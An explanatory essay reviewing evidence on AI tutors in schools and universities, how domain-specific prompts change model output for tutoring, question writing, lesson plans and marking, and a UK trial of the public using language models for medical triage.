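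Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about one fewer question in the first exercise. However, after a mistake they were more likely to get their next attempt right, and they needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer. This is indirect evidence that the tutor's replies were useful, but not a check of their accuracy. A pupil led through a problem step by step may also get the next answer right without understanding much more.

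Pupils took a test about a week later, which gives some idea of what they remembered. The mastery rule by itself led pupils to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, but they answered only 1.2 more correctly, and their later scores did not clearly improve. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the test question that matched their first exercise. The two groups did equally well on the corresponding question from a topic they hadn't practised, as we would expect if the tutor's help caused the difference.

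Three points is about as much as pupils gained from practising the topic at all. But the result is only marginally significant, and it rests on one kind of question after a single period of practice. It justifies a longer trial of the combination, but it is too early to expect higher exam results from it.

### Maryland's study assistant

The University of Maryland built its Virtual Study Assistant on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant retrieved material from readings, slides and lecture transcripts that each instructor chose. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the university's provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. In the autumn of 2025, researchers randomly selected 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. The 30 instructors taught 2,379 students in total.

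*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports that, among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the AI tutor. Participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. A later version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds an estimate for all the courses together, in which grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that isn't significant at the 5% level. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students.

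Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other ways of studying. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. In a survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions.

Few students used the assistant, which is a problem for this explanation. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the October paper's figures: about 15% of students with access used it at least once, and about 40% of those had only one session. He argues that effects this large are not believable with so little use.

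If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the average loss of 0.29 SD would have to come from 15% of the class. By the same division that gave Khan's 0.14 SD, each user would have lost about 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 3% of the class. A few questions to a chatbot could not plausibly cause a loss that large.

The pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, reports that grades also fell among students who never used the assistant. Either the assistant affected these students indirectly, or something else lowered the grades. L O L G O P also reports that an official assistant may have made AI use seem expected or permitted. Students could then have turned to ChatGPT or another chatbot for their coursework. In that case, another product's replies harmed their learning, and testing the assistant's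 own replies would not have revealed the problem.

The results could also be due to chance. Although the study had more than 2,000 students, it randomised only 30 instructors, and final grades depend partly on who does the marking. A few strict markers among the 15 instructors with the assistant could account for much of the difference in grades. Strict marking would not explain why students were less active on the course website, though instructors also differ in how much they ask students to do there.

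The trial provides little evidence about tutors that guide students towards an answer, because the assistant answered directly by default and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. The counts of requests also reflect only what students wanted and don't measure whether the replies were right. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the provost said that the university had no clear findings and would hold off on a wider release. That seems sensible, since the result is worrying but hard to explain.

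### Encouragement and guidance in Chile

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested two ways of getting students to use an assistant that was already available to all of them. The study took place in a compulsory econometrics course with about 300 participants at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. The assistant, GPT-UAI, was a custom version of ChatGPT supplied with lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters.

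Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received three messages introducing GPT-UAI and encouraging them to use it. The share who said they had used it rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm results did not measurably change. Before the final exam, Gallegos drew a new random half of the students and sent them three emails about how to study with the assistant. The emails included prompts for step-by-step reasoning, practice questions and feedback, and advised students to verify the answers. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. They did better on open questions that needed structured reasoning, but not on multiple-choice questions.

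Gallegos concludes that learning gains depend more on how students use an assistant than on whether they adopt one. The second trial supports this, but the first is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would almost certainly have missed even a very large benefit from using GPT-UAI. If using it raised a student's midterm score by 0.5 SD, the average score in the encouraged group would rise by only 0.055 SD (0.11 × 0.5), since encouragement increased use by 11 percentage points. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.12 SD between groups of this size.

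Unless chance inflated the result, the guidance emails must also have helped students who did not change how they used the assistant. The emails raised the share of students who used it mainly as a tutor by 10 percentage points. If those students accounted for the whole 0.21 SD gain, they would have gained 2.1 SD on average, which is implausibly large. Some of the other students may already have used GPT-UAI as a tutor and become better at it. Others may have tried the prompts in a different chatbot or set themselves more practice questions.

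GPT-UAI did not track individual use, so the figures on use come from a voluntary survey stapled to the exam papers. The trial measured learning, but it can't show whether the assistant's answers were accurate. A university that sent the same emails but used a different assistant might get the same benefit if the benefit came mostly from the study advice, and a smaller one if students relied on GPT-UAI's course-specific answers.

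### Goblins in Arizona

An AI tutor reached far more of its intended users in Deer Valley, Arizona. Teachers assign problems on Goblins, a maths website where an AI tutor helps pupils by text, speech or drawing on a virtual whiteboard. The district introduced it to 6,000 middle-school pupils in 2025–26, and half of them solved at least two problems a week. Barshay reports that this half scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

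The study was correlational. Nobody randomly assigned pupils to use Goblins, so the pupils who solved more problems may have been more motivated and might have scored higher anyway. Teachers' choices could also have affected the results, since some assigned it to whole classes, some only to struggling pupils, and others skipped it. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial. The published comparison covers test scores, not how often the tutor explained the maths correctly.

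Jing Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, suspects that pupils liked being able to talk to a cartoon version of their teacher. Goblins also spoke Spanish and six other languages. But only 6% of pupils used it for at least half an hour a week, which is a stricter measure of use. Khanmigo's usage figures also depend on the measure. It reached 96% of pupils if a single message counts as use, but the median pupil turned to it in only 17% of sessions that included a mistake. A school comparing two products by their "usage rate" needs to know what each company counted as use.

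Schools also need to hear about the products that didn't work. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises to summarize every study it commissioned in 2025–26, including those with disappointing results.

### The gap between access and use

Low use limits how much a better model can help. Suppose that 80% of a tutor's replies are good and that a pupil consults it in 17% of the sessions in which they make a mistake. The pupil gets good help in about 14% of those sessions (0.17 × 0.8). Making every reply good would raise this to 17%, while doubling the pupil's use instead would raise it to 27%. The 80% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the figure for Khanmigo, but doubling use would help more than making every reply good at any figure above 50%.

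Getting pupils to use an AI tutor more doesn't necessarily mean they learn more. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report two randomised trials in which elementary-school pupils used an AI reading platform either alone or with an in-person tutor. The in-person tutors increased use of the platform but, as Oreopoulos and Low note, did not raise achievement.

Khan Academy has changed Khanmigo to try to increase its use. In January 2026 it made the chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. It has since made Khanmigo part of the practice itself, so that pupils no longer have to seek it out. All its partner districts are due to use the new version this school year. A district that adopts Khanmigo now will therefore get a different product from the one in the Tennessee trial, and may not see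 the same low use.

NUMI's results give some reason to think the new design will work better, since its tutor also approached pupils after mistakes. But an American study of students beyond school age found that those who received help automatically when they seemed to be struggling did not learn significantly more than those who had to ask for it. The study is included in the November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues.

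The tutor's replies may also be the problem. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports on a study in which AI tutors were less effective than human teachers and one tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. Persuading pupils to use a tutor more could harm their learning if its feedback is poor.

### How far the results generalise

The Stanford review covers 52 papers that meet its standard for strong causal evidence, up from 20 in the March 2026 edition. The 52 include both of Google's trials and the NUMI trial. Most of the new research on students comes from universities and colleges. Only five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools, and the March edition had none. Walker and colleagues warn education leaders not to assume that the findings apply broadly, even across American schools.

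Even strong causal evidence from one setting may not hold in another, and two trials in the review had conflicting results. American college students did better when a chatbot gave them the answer and an explanation at once than when it started with hints. In an earlier trial in Turkish high schools, pupils did better with a tutor that gave hints than with an ordinary chatbot. The trials differed in students' age, country, subject and the content of the hints, so we can't tell which of these reversed the result.

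Reviews can also lose details when they condense a study. Walker and colleagues describe the gain from combining NUMI's tutor with the mastery rule as significant, while the trial's own paper reports it as only marginally significant. A school deciding whether to buy a tool should read the original papers for the two or three studies closest to its situation.

The review sorts studies by the outcome they measure: literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic results, or social and emotional outcomes. The accuracy of the AI's output isn't one of the categories. Even with 52 sound causal studies, a school could therefore have little idea how often a tutor would be wrong about the school's syllabus.

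Walker and colleagues advise schools to evaluate each tool against its intended purpose in the setting where they will use it. In their example, a school that uses AI to help teachers write feedback could check whether teachers give more useful feedback in the time they have, and whether students then do better on independent work. The school should also mark a sample of the AI's drafts before teachers edit them. If students' work doesn't improve, the marked drafts would help show whether the AI's suggestions were poor or whether good suggestions went unused.

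## Instructions written for one subject: tutors, questions and lesson plans

Khanmigo answered pupils with hints and questions, while Maryland's assistant gave students direct answers. A developer can get either behaviour from the same model by changing its domain-specific prompt.

### What a prompt contains

A language model produces its reply a word or so at a time, and everything in the prompt affects which words are likely to come next. A rule such as "don't give the answer" therefore usually works but offers no guarantee. Prompts for specialised tools typically combine several of these parts:

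| Part | Example for a maths tutor | Main effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a patient maths tutor" | Tone, vocabulary and format |
| Rules | Ask what the pupil has tried before giving a hint | What the reply includes and leaves out |
| Examples | Three good replies to pupils who are stuck | Length, layout and how to treat borderline cases |
| Retrieved documents | The textbook's pages on parallel lines | Facts, methods and terms |
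| Marking criteria | Full marks require a reason as well as an answer | The standard for judging a pupil's work |

### One model behind two prompts

A trial in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 showed how much a prompt can matter. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two maths tutors on nearly a thousand pupils. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and used the same chat window. The study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

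About 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor, or with only their notes and textbook.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes sample prompts. GPT Base's prompt gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor's much longer prompt told GPT-4 to ask for the pupil's working first, reveal as little as possible, and never give the full solution. It also included a teacher-written solution and a teacher-written list of likely mistakes for each problem. For example, when pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the prompt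 supplied the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a warning for GPT-4 to give any pupil who thought the slope was 2.

These are the control group's average scores, and the same averages with each tutor's estimated effect added:

| | Notes and textbook only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −3 to +2 percentage points. The longer prompt largely prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain in learning. Pupils who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

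Unlike GPT Base's prompt, GPT Tutor's included the correct solution and a rule against revealing it. The solution mattered a great deal for accuracy. Without it, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times.

Bastani and colleagues think that copying answers harmed pupils more than GPT Base's mistakes did. The tutor's logical errors lowered pupils' practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions, and pupils most often just asked for the answer. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. A third tutor, given the solution but no rule about hints, would have tested the claim properly.

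Current models can reliably solve school problems like these without a teacher's solution, so providing one matters less for accuracy. But because this also makes an unrestricted chatbot a better source of answers to copy, the rule about hints may matter more than it did in 2023.

Summaries of the trial sometimes omit the second prompt. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that pupils who studied maths with AI learned less than those who practised without it. This was true of pupils who used GPT Base but not of those who used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with a different prompt.

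### Fitting questions to a lecture

Prompts can also affect whether a correct output suits a particular course. *Improving LLM-Generated Educational Content* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from data science courses at the University of California San Diego. One course teaches beginners to select a column of a table by writing `df.get('salary')`, while most programmers write `df['salary']`. Both are valid code, but ordinary chatbots kept producing the second, which these students hadn't learned.

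The researchers built a tool called ContentGen that writes practice questions from lecture notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap model. They compared three prompts on 91 extracts from their own lectures:

- **Baseline:** one paragraph of instructions and the whole notebook.
- **Detailed:** the same notebook, the names of its variables, and step-by-step instructions to write a variation on the lecture's code and then a question to match.
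- **Structured:** everything in the detailed prompt, plus a summary of the lecture's topics, functions and datasets that the model had generated beforehand.

They judged each question on three measures. A question was correct if students could answer it and its solution ran properly. It had contextual fit if it reused the lecture's data and avoided anything the class hadn't covered. It was coherent if it was clear, tested the relevant idea and didn't copy anything already in the notebook.

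Only 23% of the questions from the baseline prompt fit the context, compared with 76% of those from the detailed prompt. The baseline prompt contained the entire lecture, but the model often invented new datasets or used operations that were too advanced. It also needed clear instructions on how to use the lecture. The structured prompt did best overall, though coherence was still its weakest measure.

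One researcher rated all the baseline questions, another all the detailed ones and a third all the structured ones, so differences between the prompts could partly reflect how strict each rater was. In a trial round of 55 questions, the three agreed about contextual fit 91% of the time, so strictness can't explain a rise of 53 points, though it could explain a small gap between the detailed and structured prompts.

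Six instructors from the same department then tried the structured prompt on lectures they had recently given. All six found the questions generally useful, but one received a question that used a function the class wouldn't learn for another week. They preferred to use the tool while preparing lessons, when they could check its output, rather than during class. Another university would have to repeat this test with its own instructors, because its lectures will introduce functions in a different order.

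### Lesson plans and local ideas of good teaching

People disagree more about what makes a good lesson than about whether code runs. In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues generated 90 plans for grade 8 maths, science and history lessons in the United States, 30 each with plain GPT-4 and two commercial products, MagicSchool and SchoolAI. They scored the plans for student agency (how far pupils set goals, make choices and take the initiative) and sorted the kinds of classroom talk in them.

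Plans from all three tools scored poorly. Teachers directed most activities, and the most common kind of talk was rote repetition of key facts. Pupils often worked in groups but rarely set their own goals or shared authority with the teacher.

Chen and colleagues then built their own generator on GPT-4 and put a definition of student agency in its prompt. Its lesson plans scored significantly higher in all three subjects than those the other tools produced from the same user requests. Pupils in its plans chose research topics and assessed each other's work. Plain GPT-4 was one of the other tools, so the improvement came from the prompt rather than a better model.

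But the prompt contained the same definition that the researchers used for scoring. So the result shows that GPT-4 could meet a standard it was given, but not whether pupils would learn more from these lessons. A school that favours direct instruction might also prefer the original plans. A company that builds one idea of good teaching into its prompt makes its tool more suitable for some schools and less for others.

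An earlier project in Uganda used retrieval to fit lesson plans to a national curriculum. A new secondary curriculum had made teachers' existing plans obsolete. In *New Curriculum, New Chance*, Kloker, Bukoli and Kateete (2024) built a prototype that retrieved passages from government-approved textbooks in history, maths and computing. They prompted the model to use only those passages and to follow the government's suggested format.

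Three experienced teachers rated 24 of the prototype's lesson plans, which averaged between 75% and 80% on a scale designed for East African schools. In an earlier Rwandan study with a similar scale, no teacher's plan had scored above 50%. The prototype had an advantage because it always included the required sections, but its plans still averaged 75% on the items that measured quality. The comparison with the Rwandan study is rough because the teachers, raters and curriculum were different.

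In one case, the researchers asked for a history lesson on Kenya, but the textbook had less than a page about it. The prototype produced a plan about "Mukasa" instead and invented facts, even though its prompt included an instruction to rely on the textbook. This plan still scored at least 65%, as all the plans did. Most of the score is for sound structure and teaching activities, and a plan can have both while covering the wrong topic. A school that adapts such a tool to its own textbooks should test it on topics the books barely cover.

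Supplying real documents didn't prevent invention in another project either. Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, gave GPT-4o research articles and had it write lessons for training new maths tutors. Only one of the 15 lessons had authentic references. Lessons written in one step met an average of 10.67 of 17 quality criteria, compared with 14.67 when the work was split into three steps and 13.33 when it was split into five. With only three lessons per method, the gap between three and five steps could easily be due to chance.

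### The wording of the task and the examples

A marking prompt can produce very different scores depending on how it divides up the task. In *Multi-Dimensional Performance Analysis of Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, Tran, Pierce and colleagues used 112 transcripts of English lessons in grades 4 and 5 in a Texas district. Human raters had already scored them from 1 to 4 on measures such as whether pupils supported their claims with evidence. A class got a 4 on that measure if pupils did this at least three times.

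The researchers tried four ways of asking for the same score:

- give a score from 1 to 4
- count the relevant remarks
- copy out the relevant remarks
- say yes or no for each remark, given the four turns before it

They ran these prompts on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, two small models that are now several generations old. They measured agreement with the human raters using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Asking about one remark at a time worked best, and asking directly for a score worked worst, with a kappa of at most 0.50 on every measure. Splitting long transcripts into shorter excerpts improved agreement for the prompts that had the models count or copy remarks.

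Adding ten examples raised the yes-or-no prompt's kappa by at least another 0.10. Near misses labelled "no", such as a pupil offering weak evidence, were especially useful. Examples didn't help much when the model had to count remarks, because an answer of "2" doesn't show which two remarks qualified.

The transcripts came from a trial of coaching for teachers, so Tran and colleagues could also test whether the automatic scores led to the same conclusion about the coaching as the human scores. According to the human scores, coaching improved the overall quality of discussion. The four combinations of prompt and model that agreed best with the human raters all agreed with them more closely than BERT did, an older kind of language model that the team had trained for this task. However, BERT's scores reproduced the finding about coaching, while only one of the four combinations did.

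That combination was the yes-or-no prompt with examples on Mistral. The same prompt on Vicuna did not detect the improvement. A school district evaluating its own coaching programme would need to check more than agreement with human markers, because the model's scores can agree fairly well with the markers' scores overall and still miss the change the district cares about.

### Telling the model it is an expert

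Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an experienced teacher or doctor. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested such roles on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one.

In one example, a small model had to give the probability that two dice total at least 3. With no assigned role, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one gives less. When given the role of a maths expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3.

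Long expert roles did improve some replies, as rated by another model on a ten-point scale. They raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and technology answers, mainly through better structure, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. On one test, giving models the role of a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests they refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

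Newer models may not lose accuracy in this way. Two of the six models had been trained on worked reasoning, and almost any long role description improved their scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not the role matched the subject. The extra text may have mattered more than the expertise it described.

Other tests also suggest that roles improve style more than accuracy. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025), seven doctor roles gave six models no significant gain on medical questions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that roles made replies better organised, easier to use and more suitable in tone, but also led to more made-up details and more breaches of explicit instructions. A teacher who checks the output may find a more professional reply more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

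### Why a prompt may not travel

A prompt that works well usually contains many details specific to the place where it was written. GPT Tutor's solutions and lists of mistakes followed the Turkish education ministry's syllabus, and LearnLM's instructions in the English trial specified British measures. A school in another country could keep the rules about hints, but it would need its own teachers to write the rest.

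Copying a prompt from one lesson to another can also carry over errors. The sample GPT Tutor prompt for the parallel lines problem describes the pupil as learning about conditional propositions, a topic in logic. This was probably left over from another lesson. It may have done little harm, since the full problem came later in the prompt, but a wrong curriculum or age group could easily be carried over in the same way.

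Examples can be just as specific to one setting. The ones in the discussion-scoring study came from pupils aged roughly 9 to 11 and showed what counts as good evidence at that age. If a secondary school reused them, the model might give 16-year-olds full marks for very simple arguments. The instructions would still be clear and the scores would look normal, so someone would have to compare the scores with teachers' marks to notice the problem.

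A prompt may also suit only the model it was written for. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess puzzles, which a computer can mark easily. They used software to search for better prompts for eight models. They then took the best prompt found for each of seven of these models and tried it on the other seven models. Of these 49 combinations, 31 improved accuracy, 16 reduced it and two made no difference.

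The size of a prompt's gain on its own model poorly predicted its effect on other models. The prompt with the largest such gain, from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt from a much weaker model, Jev 1.13, improved all seven other models.

Studies of other tasks also have mixed results:

- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model mostly had no effect or did harm on another, with an average change in accuracy of −1.4%. The task was to judge whether one statement follows from another.
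- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually still beat the starting prompt on two other models, but by less. In a few cases they did worse.
- In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened sets of examples usually worked on other models too, although one from a Qwen model failed on all five of the others.

*PMPO* (2025) warns that prompts tuned on large models often do worse on small ones. In its test of following directions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 77.2% with a prompt tuned for it and 58.4% with one tuned on a much larger Qwen model. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better with the Qwen prompt (86.0%) than with its own (80.0%). A school therefore has to test a borrowed prompt on the model it uses, because the prompt can do better or much worse than one tuned for that model.

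An average across models can hide differences between them. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel tested two new prompts on ten ChatGPT models that advised on whether to seek medical care. The better prompt raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 67.6%, with most of the gain in cases where patients could look after themselves. Models without built-in reasoning had rarely or never recommended self-care under the old prompt but began to do so under the new one. A clinic that uses only one model would need the result for that model.

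### The best of ten prompts

Developers often try several prompts and keep the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high, even if they mark every answer correctly.

Suppose a school tries ten prompts for a maths tutor, and each would answer 80% of all pupils' questions correctly. The school tests each prompt on 100 questions. By chance, some prompts will score above 80% and others below, with a standard deviation of:

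√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true figure:

80% + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 86%

The school would probably choose a prompt that scored about 86% and believe it was better than the others, even though all ten were equally good. There is about a 75% chance that at least one would score 85% or more.

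The winning prompt scored above 80% by luck on those 100 questions, and its expected score on 100 new questions of the same kind is 80%. A single retest could still give anything from about 72% to 88%, so 400 new questions would be better, because they narrow the range to about 76% to 84%. The school should retest only the prompt it has chosen, because retesting all ten and reporting the highest score would repeat the problem.

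Now suppose the school wants to use the prompt with a different curriculum, where its true accuracy is 75%. It will score around 75% on fresh questions from that curriculum, 11 points below its earlier 86%. Only 5 of those points are due to the change of curriculum. The other 6 were inflation in the earlier score from choosing the best of ten. The school might blame the new curriculum for the whole fall unless it also tests the prompt on unused questions from the old one, which would separate the two effects.

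In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong whatever the prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, giving a model a prompt tuned for another model left about 90% of its answers unchanged. If any two of the school's ten prompts produced the same answers that often, the best score would average about 83% instead of 86%. The inflation is smaller, but it could still determine which prompt the school buys or keeps.

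Testing a tuned prompt on new questions of the same kind corrects for the chance that it was selected by luck, but doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to a different task. Lesort and colleagues tuned their prompts on 559 puzzles and scored them on another 559. For Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the best method raised accuracy on the second set from 26.3% to 33.9%, so the gain wasn't just luck with the first set. But when the model played up to ten moves against a strong chess program from ordinary opening positions, its moves were not significantly better than with the original prompt.

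A school that tunes a tutor's prompt on algebra questions and checks it on unused algebra questions still needs to test it on geometry questions if it plans to use the tutor for geometry.

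## Medical assistants used by the public and by trained staff

A prompt that suits the subject and the model can still give poor results because of who is using it. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind Maryland's study assistant, was also used in three medical trials with very different users. Members of the British public were worse at identifying possible medical conditions with a language model than when they looked them up themselves. German medical students more than doubled their score. Clinical officers in Kenya wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients didn't measurably recover more often.

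### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each person read one or two short written cases from a set of ten and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then said which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

Three doctors wrote the cases and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The cases ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. They also included irrelevant details about the person's lifestyle and medical history, because real patients have to work out what is worth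 mentioning.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers.

The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full cases, but much of that performance disappeared once people were involved:

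| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points from the full case to the conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the user's answer. The scoring may exaggerate the total drop. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right.

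Users were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 34.5% of the people using a model succeeded, about 48% of the control group did. Looking things up in the usual way worked better than using a chatbot, but still failed more than half the time.

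Rough arithmetic suggests that accuracy suffered more because users missed relevant conditions that came up in conversation than because such conditions never came up. Users named a relevant condition about half as often as one came up. If the models had drawn out every symptom and mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of conversations, but users had still named one only half as often, users would have reached about 48%, roughly level with the control group. If users had instead named a relevant condition whenever one came up, they would have reached about 69%.

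### Choosing where to go for help

The models were worse at choosing a health service than at naming the condition, although the choice of service matters more for safety. When given the whole case, they recommended the right service 56.3% of the time on average. People who used the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

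Users would therefore have been wrong more than four times in ten even with perfect communication. The answer key is also specific to Britain, because the five options follow how the NHS is organised.

### Thirty conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 35% to 70%.

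Users also affected the replies in less obvious ways. Several asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. One explained a decision by saying that the AI seemed pretty confident. Another held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions later.

The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

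In one conversation, the model recommended calling part of an American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. The user was in Britain, where the emergency number is 999. A medical exam wouldn't reveal this fault, because exams don't test knowledge of which number to call.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Researchers often test medical models on exam questions or on conversations with simulated patients (language models told to play a patient). Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted how well people did when using the models.

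The exam comparison used 236 questions about the conditions in the study's cases, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a service. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were also a poor predictor of which cases users would find hard.

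Noise could explain some of that missing relationship, since only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. A model that would get 80% of all tinnitus questions right could easily score 67% or 100% on six of them. But this noise can't explain why users scored so much lower almost everywhere.

For the other comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the written case, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. It did this ten times for each combination of model and case. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both well above the real users' rates.

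A test that gives inflated scores could still be useful if it showed which cases cause trouble. The researchers therefore calculated how well the simulated patients' score on each case predicted the real users' score. A coefficient of 1 would mean that where simulated patients did 10 points better, people did too, while 0 would mean no relationship:

| Model consulted | Choosing a service | Naming a relevant condition |
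|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulations did not help predict who would name a relevant condition. The figures for choosing a service are harder to interpret, because in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients were right either every time or never. If people scored 30% on every case where the simulation scored 0%, and 60% on every case where it scored 100%, the coefficient would be only 0.3, even though the simulation had perfectly separated the harder cases from the easier ones. Simulated patients might therefore help to find difficult cases even with a coefficient of about 0.3, but ten cases per model are too few to tell.

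GPT-4o also had the entire case in its prompt and has far more medical knowledge than most patients. Telling it to act as if it had none doesn't remove that knowledge, and the same problem affects simulated students.

### Real patients and newer models

The people in the Oxford trial earned £2.25 for reading about symptoms they didn't have, and they had only that text to draw on if the model asked a question. A person with a real headache can say exactly where it hurts, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse, and researchers disagree about whether written cases are a fair test of triage.

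The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The University of Oxford (2026) published the results in February 2026 with the warning that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports this for three older models in an ordinary chat window, but it is weaker evidence about newer ones. Greater medical knowledge alone could hardly have improved the naming of conditions, since the models already managed that in 95% of cases. A newer model would instead have to get more information from users and explain its suggestions more clearly. Better medical judgement could directly improve the choice of service.

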